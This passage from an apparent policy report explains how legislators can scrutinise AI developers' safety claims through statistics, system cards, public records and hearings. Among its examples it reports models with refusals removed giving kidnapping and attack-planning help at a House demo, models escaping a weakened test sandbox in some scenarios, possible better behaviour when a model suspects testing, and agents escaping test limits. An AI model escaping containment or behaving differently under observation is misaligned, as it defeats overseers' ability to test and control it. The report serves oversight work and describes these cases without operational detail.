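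The name of an AI developer could have the same effect as the word "private". A senator who distrusts or admires OpenAI may misread a table when the results for the company's model contradict that opinion. Given the Danish result, a simple precaution would be for a staff member to replace the companies' names with letters before anyone interprets the figures.

### Changing beliefs

Politicians and officials want evidence, and it changes their minds. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities for *How Research Affects Policy*. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued larger studies more, and changed their beliefs after learning the results.

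*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) compared how far participants' beliefs moved with how far they should have moved. The 400 participants, most recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, were researchers, aid agency staff and government officials. About a fifth were government officials, and legislators were not one of the groups. Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment by spreading probability over a range of outcomes. They then saw results from two hypothetical studies, one of which was two percentage points above or below what they had expected, and estimated again.

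A new result should count for more when it is more precise. Bayesian updating, the standard formula, gives the new result a weight equal to the variance of the person's existing belief divided by the sum of that variance and the result's own variance. Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a study then finds a gain of 4. If the study's standard deviation is 1, the weight is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the official should expect 3.6 points. If the study's standard deviation is 4, the weight falls to 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2, and the official should expect only 2.4.

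Participants paid too little attention to this difference in precision. They also changed their estimates more after good news than after equally bad news. Vivalt and Coville calculate that the two biases could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the formula implies, and to give a range of likely values 31% too narrow. Officials, aid staff and researchers did not differ significantly in these biases. But officials began with higher expectations than researchers and were more confident in them, although they knew less about the programmes.

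A preference for good news would be especially harmful to someone reading a developer's own report, where an admission of failure is usually much stronger evidence than a claim of success. But it is uncertain how this bias would affect legislators reading about AI. The participants probably hoped that aid programmes work, whereas a legislator who wants stricter AI laws may be more easily convinced by reports of failure.

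The neglect of precision probably carries over more directly, because it concerns how people read statistics. Participants took more account of precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals, so developers could help readers by printing the number of trials next to every percentage. Anthropic's 3.1% rate of sandbox violations for Mythos 5.2 came from more than 1,800 scenarios, so it represents about 56 cases. Allowing only for chance, the true rate for such scenarios would be between roughly 2.3% and 3.9%. Two cases in 65 scenarios would also be 3.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 10%.

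A large sample can also give false reassurance. Nakajima (2021) asked officials in US state and local education agencies to choose between research studies. They preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but they did not prefer experiments to observational studies, even though experiments are usually stronger evidence of cause and effect. An AI evaluation with 50,000 tasks may impress similar readers even if none of the tasks resembles the use that worries a committee.

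Officials may also give great weight to personal advice. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) reports a choice experiment in which policymakers would accept a programme with an estimated effect on enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it. Most such programmes have a total effect smaller than that. One adviser's opinion can therefore outweigh a large measured difference, though this is not necessarily a mistake, because the expert may know something that the studies missed.

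### Acting on a briefing

Zelizer tested whether briefing legislators on a bill made them more likely to cosponsor it. He worked as an intern for a bipartisan veterans' caucus in the legislature of a US state that he does not name. He met individually with 76 members of the lower house and briefed each on four bills, chosen at random from 16 on veterans' affairs. The briefings covered the current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others.

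That figure shows that briefings influence legislators, but not that briefings improve their judgement, since a persuasive but misleading briefing might have had the same effect. One of the 16 bills offers some evidence on judgement. It contained a serious drafting error, which Zelizer pointed out in his briefings and the sponsor corrected before the vote. About 93% of the legislators Zelizer had not briefed on it voted for the bill, and support was about 17 percentage points lower among those he had briefed. Zelizer warns against reading too much into a single bill that he singled out afterwards. Still, the result suggests that legislators will act on a specific flaw when someone they trust explains it. It also suggests that a warning can continue to affect votes after the flaw has been fixed, which matters for system cards that developers correct after publication.

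Briefings had little effect on legislators who rarely supported the sponsor's other bills. Zelizer combined this experiment with a second one the next year and found that sharing an office with a briefed colleague was nearly 80% as effective as being briefed. One aide's misreading of a safety report could spread through a legislature in the same way.

The source of a briefing may matter as much as its contents. In the second experiment, reported in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), a caucus staff member gave some legislators information about veterans' bills, and a disabled veteran who campaigned on the subject gave the same information to others. The staff member's briefings raised support for the bills by about 4 percentage points after adjustment for differences between the bills, while the campaigner's had no detectable effect. The comparison was small,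 with 29 legislators assigned to the staff member and 24 to the campaigner. But three further experiments, in which a college lobbyist and the head of a trade association contacted legislators in another state, also found no effect.

Camp and colleagues suggest that nonpartisan staff may be more credible than outside advocates. If so, a developer's claim that a safeguard works could have little effect when it comes from the company and considerably more when a committee aide repeats it. That would be reasonable if the aide had checked the claim, but if the aide had only summarised it, the company would benefit from the aide's credibility without the claim having been checked.

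Briefings can also change what governments do. In their other experiment, Hjort and colleagues told Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes, and the mayors' municipalities became more likely to send such letters. That policy was cheap and easy to adopt. A legislator who understands a safety report perfectly may still not know what to do, because these reports rarely point to such a simple policy.

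### Live demonstrations

Two House meetings in April 2026 show the difference between hearing about an AI danger and seeing one. On 16 April, an Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news article on Representative Dave Min's website, many members openly worried about Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model was too good at breaking into computer systems for general release. Representative Eli Crane asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". None of the questions in the article was about the tests behind Anthropic's claim.

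Six days later, members could try some models themselves. The House Homeland Security Committee invited all House members to a closed session run by a counterterrorism research centre at the Department of Homeland Security. Nickel (2026), in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*, reports that the researchers had brought "abliterated" models, whose refusal mechanism had been disabled. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress. He said the model took less than three seconds to suggest ways of finding the victim and the best places to act.

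The researchers also described asking an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary that would harm as many people as possible. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

Members understandably found this convincing. Garbarino chose his own question, so he did not have to trust a developer to pick a representative test. He saw the answer immediately and needed no statistics to understand it, and the imagined victim was someone like him. Such a session is also useful evidence when a developer claims that something is impossible. If a developer told Congress that nobody could get bomb-making instructions from its model, a single successful attempt would disprove the claim.

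Lawmakers cannot tell from a single example how often a model fails. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of the prompts that a skilled attacker tries. Someone who tries 300 of these prompts before a meeting has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then show it to lawmakers. They would see the same thing if the model failed half the time. A single refusal is no more informative, because a model that answered one in ten dangerous requests would still refuse a randomly chosen one 90% of the time. Lawmakers who saw only that refusal could easily conclude that the safeguards were sound.

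The April session raised a further difficulty because an abliterated model has been deliberately altered to answer dangerous questions. Its answers show what the model can do without its safeguards, but not how often the safeguards on ordinary products fail. Disabling refusals this way requires the model's weights, so the session was most relevant to whether developers should publish weights, and much less relevant to a system card for a model whose weights the developer keeps secret. The organisers also concealed the models' names, so members could not compare what they saw with any developer's claims.

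Members also could not easily judge the quality of the answers. A kidnapping plan produced in three seconds may be wrong, or may contain nothing a web search would not find. Representative Andy Ogles said after the session that easy access to such tools made it more likely that "the wrong person gets their hands on this". His point about access is sound, but the added danger depends on whether the answers would have helped.

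To learn how often a safeguard fails, a committee could ask the presenters to choose a list of prompts in advance, run them all on a named product with its normal filters on, and report every result. If 300 varied prompts produced no dangerous answers, members could be about 95% confident that the failure rate for similar prompts was below 1%.

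## What can a legislative office check from the public record?

Few committees will arrange such a test for every claim that matters to them. But a staff member without technical training can check a lot in a day or two, using only the safety document, the developer's earlier promises, press coverage and company filings. These checks are good for catching late, incomplete or inconsistent documents, but they rarely show that a safety claim is true.

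Google's release of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025 led 60 British parliamentarians to accuse the company of breaking its promises.

### Did the document come out on time?

An aide needs the dates when the public could first use the model and when the document appeared. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card 22 days later, on 16 April. According to TIME, the card was eight pages long, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April, 34 days after the model became available, Google updated the card with a 17-page document that gave results for specific evaluations. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking, though not to a dangerous level.

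Google's explanation depended on what counts as a release. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that this was an "experimental" version, that Google had already run safety tests, and that a model card would follow at the production launch. Doshi described such versions as limited releases, but TIME points out that Google had rolled this one out days earlier to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. It is safer to use the date when ordinary people got access, whatever the developer called the version.

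Before calling a document missing, an aide should also check that the developer owed one. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model", as Nolan (2025) noted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. That argument may be weak, but it concerns which models the promise covers rather than when a report is due.

A late document shows that the developer released the model before telling the public what it had found, but not that the developer skipped the tests or that the model was dangerous. A document published on time shows even less. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and the system card for those models are both dated 9 November, so Anthropic passes this check.

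### Does it contain what the developer promised?

The simplest method is to list what the company promised to report and note the page that covers each item, leaving a blank where none does. Nolan and Kahn (2025) list Google's commitments in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. At the White House in July 2023, Google promised reports covering safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In Seoul in May 2024, it promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments helped assess its models' risks.

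The list should quote these promises exactly, because they have exceptions. The White House pledge covered only major public models more powerful than the best then available. The Seoul pledge let companies withhold details of their safety work if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the harm would outweigh the benefit to society.

PauseAI, an activist group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, made this comparison for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google broke the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment and explicitly broke its promise to explain the role of outsiders. The second accusation is stronger because the first model card did not mention external testing, and the revision mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them.

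If an item on the list is blank, the developer either broke its promise or relied on an exception, and an office can write to ask which. A full list doesn't show how good the work was, because a developer that promised to report its adversarial testing keeps that promise whether its testers spent two days or two months on it.

### Who tested the model, and when?

Google at first would not say whether the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Nolan and Kahn asked in April 2025, a spokesperson described Google's own pre-release testing but did not address the question about governments.

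On 29 August, PauseAI UK published an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). News reports said 60 parliamentarians had signed it, and its web page now lists 63. They come from both Houses of Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and include the former defence secretary Lord Browne. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and state for each release which governments and other outsiders tested the model and when.

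PauseAI UK organised the campaign. The letter went out from its address, its volunteers emailed their MPs asking them to sign, and the group gave TIME the text before publication. The signatories were therefore relying on an advocacy group, which is a reason to check the letter. Any office could have done so, because PauseAI's timeline links to press reports and to archived copies of both versions of the model card.

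The public record supports the letter's main complaint, but not all of its details. The letter says the first card appeared "a month later", but the gap was 22 days, and it omits the evaluation results that Google added on 28 April. It also doesn't show that Google was the worst offender. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that other companies had apparently broken their promises too and that his group chose Google because DeepMind is based in London. For example, xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July.

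Google replied that it was keeping its promises. Its spokesperson wrote that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Nolan quoted the statement in Fortune on the day of the letter. A reader could easily have concluded that the institute (UK AISI) had tested Gemini 2.5 before its public release.

TIME obtained the missing date from Google, which said it had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release on 25 March. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers.

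Google's statement can still be accurate, because it contains no date and a company that calls its first public version experimental can regard later testing as part of development. But a test that starts after the release cannot inform the decision to release, which was the point of the promise to assess risks before deployment. A committee that asks whether the institute tested the model will truthfully be told yes, so it would learn more by asking on what date the institute first had access, and to which version.

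The version matters because developers keep changing a model until they release it. thezvi reports that METR, one of the outside testers of Claude Mythos 5.2, tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic released. If the stronger version could not do something dangerous, the released one probably can't either. But METR's results would not show whether safeguards that Anthropic added after the test are effective.

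If a document does not name its testers, nobody outside the company can ask them what they found. A legislative office can use names, dates and versions to ask, but it cannot learn the findings from those details alone.

### How many trials, and compared with what?

A legislator cannot tell how much weight to give a percentage without the number of trials behind it and something to compare it with. Anthropic supplied both for the test in which Mythos 5.2 reached outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. Help Net Security also gives the rates for four other Claude models. The table assumes exactly 1,800 scenarios for each model, slightly fewer than Anthropic ran. Its last column shows the range in which the true rate on such scenarios probably lies, accounting only for chance.

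| Model | Reported rate | Cases in 1,800 | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 56 | 2.3–3.9% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 59 | 2.5–4.1% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 92 | 4.1–6.1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 378 | 19–23% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 702 | 37–41% |

An aide can approximate these ranges with a phone calculator. The square root of 56 is about 7.5, and doubling it gives 15. The plausible range is therefore 56 plus or minus 15, which is 41 to 71 cases, or 2.3% to 3.9%. This shortcut works well for small percentages but gives too wide a range for large ones.

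Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differed by only three cases. Two models with identical true rates would differ by at least that much about three-quarters of the time, so the test gives no good reason to think either is better behaved. Anthropic would need roughly 120,000 scenarios per model to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 percentage points. Mythos 5 broke the rules in about 650 more scenarios than Mythos 5.2, which is far too many for chance to explain.

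The developer's choice of comparison can change a reader's impression. "Down from 39% to 3.1%" and "3.1%, about the same as Opus 5.5" are both accurate, and the first describes a real improvement on this test. But a reader who sees only the first might think Mythos 5.2 is exceptional.

The calculation treats each scenario as independent evidence. If many of the 1,800 scenarios are small variations on the same few situations, the true ranges are wider, and the evidence for a difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is even weaker.

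None of the five rates applies to ordinary use. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and a model could complete most of the scenarios only by escaping it. If one ordinary task in 10,000 resembles these scenarios and the 3.1% rate holds, Mythos 5.2 would break out about three times in a million tasks. If one in 100 does, it would break out about 310 times. The public record does not show which figure is closer to the truth. Stronger sandboxes should lower the real number, but a model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse outside the test. Anthropic has not reported the size of that effect, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

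Aides can also check whether a reported improvement is relative or in percentage points. In another Anthropic test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. A company could truthfully advertise this as a gain of 8.3 percentage points, a 10% increase in flaws found, or a 44% reduction in flaws missed.

### What changed since the last version?

System cards can change within days of publication. One day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model and corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic listed another set of corrections. Most were trivial, such as switching to American spelling, but one concerned how the company had described some of its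 safeguards, which an office that read only part of the list could miss.

A list of changes covers only what the developer chose to log. An aide who saves a dated copy on the day of release can compare it with the current version in an ordinary word processor. If nobody saved a copy, the Internet Archive may have one, as it did for both versions of the Gemini card.

Comparing a new model's card with its predecessor's is harder, because the definitions may have changed as well as the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes changes to the company's policy since the previous report, including two revised danger thresholds and a change in what it redacts. If a developer gives two models the same rating under different definitions, the second may still be more dangerous.

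Results can also change while the conclusion stays the same. In one exercise, expert teams used Mythos 5.2 to produce biological research reports, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 remained below its second threshold for biological risk. That conclusion had some support, since no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have changed it.

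Without such a score, a developer can dismiss each small increase as unimportant even when the increases add up to a large one. An office can help guard against this by comparing a new card with one from a year earlier as well as with the previous one. An unexplained change is a reason to ask a question, not proof of concealment. Even when a conclusion stays the same, it may rest on quite different evidence from last time.

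### Does it agree with the company's other statements?

Developers do not always give customers, investors and governments matching accounts. Securities filings are especially useful for comparison because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the filing and the previous day's Mythos 5.2 card can both be true despite their apparent contradiction, because the card is about one model, while the filing is about Anthropic's overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build.

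Zinner also compared three versions of the same paragraph. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the new determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so an office that followed only the company's safety publications would have missed it.

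This comparison took time but no mathematics, and it could not show whether Anthropic's determination was right. Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to judge, and the filing omits the names of the future models and the expected speed-up. To check the determination, a committee would have to request unpublished records.

When two statements conflict, a legislative office can first check whether they concern the same model, date and definition. If they do, at least one is wrong or out of date. Agreement between statements is weaker evidence that they are accurate than it seems, because the same staff may have written both from the same mistaken results.

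### What do disclosure scores measure?

Several outside projects compare what companies publish, which can save an office some of this work. The latest edition of the best-known one, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in the middle.

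The average had fallen from 58 the year before. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, so the fall cannot be put down to secrecy alone. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers had to compile Anthropic's report themselves, and companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that scores depend heavily on effort.

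The index awards points for disclosure, so a high score is not evidence that a model is safe. A developer that evaluates its model's risks and publishes the results earns the point even if the results are alarming. Many indicators, such as the water used in training and the company's organisation chart, have little to do with danger. Only ten of the 100 indicators are in the groups on risks and on safeguards built into the model, so a developer could in theory miss all ten and still score 90. A company with a harmless model may also score low because it has few staff to prepare disclosures.

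Another project tries to grade safety itself. In the summer of 2026, seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI risk. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+ and that no company received an A in any of the six categories. These grades are closer to what legislators want to know, but the experts relied on public information and the companies' own answers to a survey. Four companies did not answer it, so a poor grade may partly reflect a missing response. The grades also depend on the experts' views about which risks matter most.

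Legislators can learn more from the individual indicators than from the totals. For example, Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model may have memorised the answers. They also found that AI21 Labs, an AI developer, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM disclosed six items that no other company did. If another developer tells a committee that it cannot publish one of those six, the committee can ask why IBM could.

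## What do company records and sworn testimony add?

When public documents are not enough, a legislature can ask a company for private ones and question its staff. If the company refuses, the legislature can sometimes compel it. Private documents and testimony mainly add evidence of what a developer knew when it made a safety claim, which published documents rarely contain.

### From a letter to contempt

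The table lists a legislature's tools from weakest to strongest. The select committees in the British column are cross-party groups of MPs, most of which scrutinise a government department and the policy areas it covers.

| Tool | US Congress | UK Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member can send one, and a company can ignore it | The same |
| Briefing | Any member or aide can ask for one, usually with no oath or transcript | The same |
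| Committee request | A chair asks for documents or answers by a deadline | A select committee does the same and often publishes the replies |
| Hearing under oath | A committee can swear in its witnesses | A select committee can too, but rarely does |
| Subpoena | Committees can issue one. Many House chairs can do so alone, but Senate chairs usually need a vote or the minority's agreement | A select committee can order people in the UK to attend or hand over papers |
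| Contempt | The full House or Senate votes, and then prosecutors or a court must act | The committee reports the refusal to the House of Commons, which can reprimand the offender |

Even a polite request can help if the answers are published. In 2025 the Commons Treasury Committee asked technology firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, how they had prepared for failures of the AI systems that banks use. It planned to publish the replies, according to City AM's *UK Treasury questions OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta over AI in financial services*. Committees also write to ministers, as the Commons science committee did in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits.

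Forcing a company to hand over records can take a long time. In October 2015 a US Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising site that described its screening of adult adverts as industry-leading. Backpage resisted, the Senate voted 96–0 to sue, and a court ordered the company to comply the following August. In January 2017 the subcommittee reported that Backpage had deleted words suggesting that an advert offered a child, such as "lolita", and then published the advert. With a similar delay, an AI developer could release several new models before a committee saw the records on the first.

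Punishment for contempt also depends on other people's decisions. The US House held Steve Bannon and Mark Meadows in contempt during its inquiry into the attack on the Capitol. The Justice Department prosecuted Bannon, who served four months in prison, but declined to prosecute Meadows. British committees have a weaker threat, because the Commons has not imprisoned anyone since 1880. When the political strategist Dominic Cummings refused an order to give evidence in 2018, the Commons eventually admonished him, but he still did not appear.

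In the US, anyone who knowingly and wilfully lies about an important fact in a committee's investigation can be imprisoned for up to five years, even if they were not under oath. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty to this in 2018 over a written statement to two committees. The law may not cover a false reply to a single member's letter if no committee is investigating. In Britain, a witness who lies under oath can be prosecuted for perjury, and misleading a committee without an oath is a contempt of Parliament. In 2016 the Commons admonished two former News of the World executives for misleading a committee seven years earlier.

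None of these laws requires a witness to be helpful. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a businessman whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had held one for about six months, which was true, but he had also held one himself. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction, reasoning that the questioner should have noticed the evasion and pressed him. The laws also don't punish a witness who says something false but believes it, so a company takes little legal risk by sending someone who knows few of the details.

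### Records written before anyone asked

An engineer who writes to a colleague that a filter misses half of all dangerous requests is usually trying to get the filter fixed, and neither expects a committee to read the message. By contrast, a company's reply to a committee goes through lawyers and policy staff, who know which answers would hurt the company.

Suppose the aide who was 70% confident in a safeguard reads an internal message in which one engineer tells another that it works. If the chance of such a message is 90% when the safeguard works and 30% when it does not (these figures are again illustrative), reading it would raise the aide's confidence to 87.5%, compared with 73.5% after the developer's published report. A dated record can also show when the company learned of a problem, which no later test of the product can do.

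But internal records can mislead too. Staff joke, exaggerate and make mistakes, and those who expect a lawsuit may avoid writing things down. The company normally searches its own files, so it can still disclose selectively. Warnings can also look clearer in hindsight. If 1,000 engineers each raise one concern a month, they will raise 12,000 in a year, and after an accident a few are bound to look like predictions of it. To judge whether the company was reckless to ignore those few, a committee would need to see how it handled other warnings that looked equally serious at the time.

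### Boeing's records on the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a false reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

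After the first crash, Boeing assured the public that the MAX was as safe as any aeroplane that had ever flown. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure began investigating after the second crash. In October 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, admitted to the committee that the company had made mistakes. When the committee asked why MCAS had relied on one sensor, he said Boeing would have decided differently if it had known then what it knew now.

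The committee could compare that answer with what Boeing had known. It collected about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, the regulator), airlines and others, and interviewed about two dozen people. Its September 2020 report describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic", the category for failures that could destroy the aircraft. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react within four seconds, and the company did not tell the FAA about the test.

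Boeing staff noted in the minutes of a June 2013 meeting that presenting MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator sessions. In a 2015 email, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2017, Boeing learned that an alert meant to warn pilots when the plane's two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

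The committee accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and the FAA of failing in its oversight. It also noted that the FAA had certified the plane as complying with the rules. The certificate was accurate, but a legislator who checked only that would not have learned about the single sensor.

The records left some points in dispute. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and Republicans did not endorse all its conclusions. The most quoted record was also ambiguous. In 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers argued that he was describing a faulty simulator, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

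Congress could have requested most of these records years earlier, but nobody there had heard of the software, so nobody had a reason to ask for the minutes of a meeting about it. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and Congress expanded such delegation in a law signed on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the first crash. In December 2018 the FAA privately estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The committee released the estimate a year later.

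### The chatbot rules Meta did not publish

Senator Josh Hawley knew which record to ask for in August 2025 because a journalist had already obtained it. Reuters had reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. One passage allowed them to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passage an error that contradicted its policies, and removed it. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, so the passage is less likely to have been a simple mistake.

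Hawley learned the name of a document from the leak, so he could ask for its drafts and who had approved them. In September he widened the inquiry after three parents testified about harm to their children. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) contains the letter he sent to Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap. He set a deadline of 17 October and invited companies worried about confidential material to negotiate an agreement with his staff. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had turned down an invitation to testify.

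Hawley called these demands and signed them as chairman of a Judiciary subcommittee, but they were requests without the legal force of a subpoena. The leaked document is strong evidence of what Meta's staff had authorised, but an investigator would need the logs to establish how often the chatbots held such conversations. The parents' testimony cannot show how common the harm was, though it gave the subcommittee a good reason to ask.

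### Sworn answers in New York

A city council can use similar powers. On 5 October 2026, New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks while considering ten bills. Meta had agreed to attend, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to its speaker, Julie Menin, in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceX did not attend despite receiving a subpoena. The company wrote that it wanted to work with the city, but the city was pursuing legal action by the day of the hearing, CBS News reported in *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*.

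Menin asked the four companies under oath to promise not to release a model that failed an internal test, or a test by outsiders the company had not chosen. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer answered that the company would not release models it did not consider safe. Dwyer added that outside bodies and the US and British governments contributed to OpenAI's evaluations, and that the company had delayed releases to strengthen safeguards and would do so again.

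The answer left the decision with OpenAI. If an evaluator chosen by the council failed a model and OpenAI thought the test was badly designed, the company could release the model without breaking Dwyer's promise. A question about the past would have been harder to sidestep, such as whether any outside evaluator had advised OpenAI against a release and what the company did. Records could contradict a false answer. A broken promise is much harder to prosecute, because the witness may have meant it at the time.

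Menin also pressed the companies to quantify the risk of a catastrophe and concluded that none of them could. Anthropic's Logan Graham pointed out that his company publishes estimates of how likely some threats are. Google's Alice Friend said the science was not yet rigorous enough to give precise probabilities. Menin called the answers "troubling at best", but Friend may have been right. If so, putting witnesses under oath could not have produced the precise figures Menin wanted.

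### What MPs heard in October

Eight days later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned the same four companies. It had written to them on 22 September with ten questions and asked for written replies before the session, as LBC reported in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), the committee's page for the session, lists three panels, beginning with independent researchers, including former employees. The committee then immediately put the researchers' evidence to the companies, and finished with officials from the government and the AI Security Institute. This order gave the companies less time to prepare a reply and let MPs ask the officials about what both the researchers and the companies had said.

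All four company witnesses worked on policy, so they were best placed to answer questions about rules and commitments, and they disagreed about both. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Liam Booth-Smith wanted binding rules and OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon wanted some binding rules, starting with incident reports. When asked directly whether he supported a binding framework, Google DeepMind's Owen Larter spoke about standards instead. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told Wired that he had wanted to expose such differences and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. The session was therefore partly an argument for legislation, though MPs could not have created the companies' disagreement by themselves.

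Duff Gordon told MPs that OpenAI had scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not refuse enough requests and its alignment had not progressed enough, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. This is evidence about conduct, and it is better than a general assurance because holding back a finished model costs money. But OpenAI was acting on its own judgement, so Menin's question remains open.

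MPs came close to that question when they asked what the companies would do if the security services or the institute warned them about a model. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that Booth-Smith promised to withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. Duff Gordon said that OpenAI could halt training or release if it controlled the model, though it does not always control models hosted by other companies. Neither answer bound the company to follow the judgment of the security services or the institute.

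The officials' answers were probably the most informative, because they were admissions. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not certify models and could not stop a company from releasing one that the institute thought dangerous. Cat Little, the senior official at the Cabinet Office, agreed that the regime was entirely voluntary for now. Without these answers, a legislator who saw the institute listed among a model's testers in a system card could easily think that it had certified the model or could have blocked its release.

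The committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) five weeks later. It concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. The hearing supports that conclusion well, but it gave MPs much less help in deciding whether any particular model was safe. They would have needed test records to decide that.

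### What can insiders establish?

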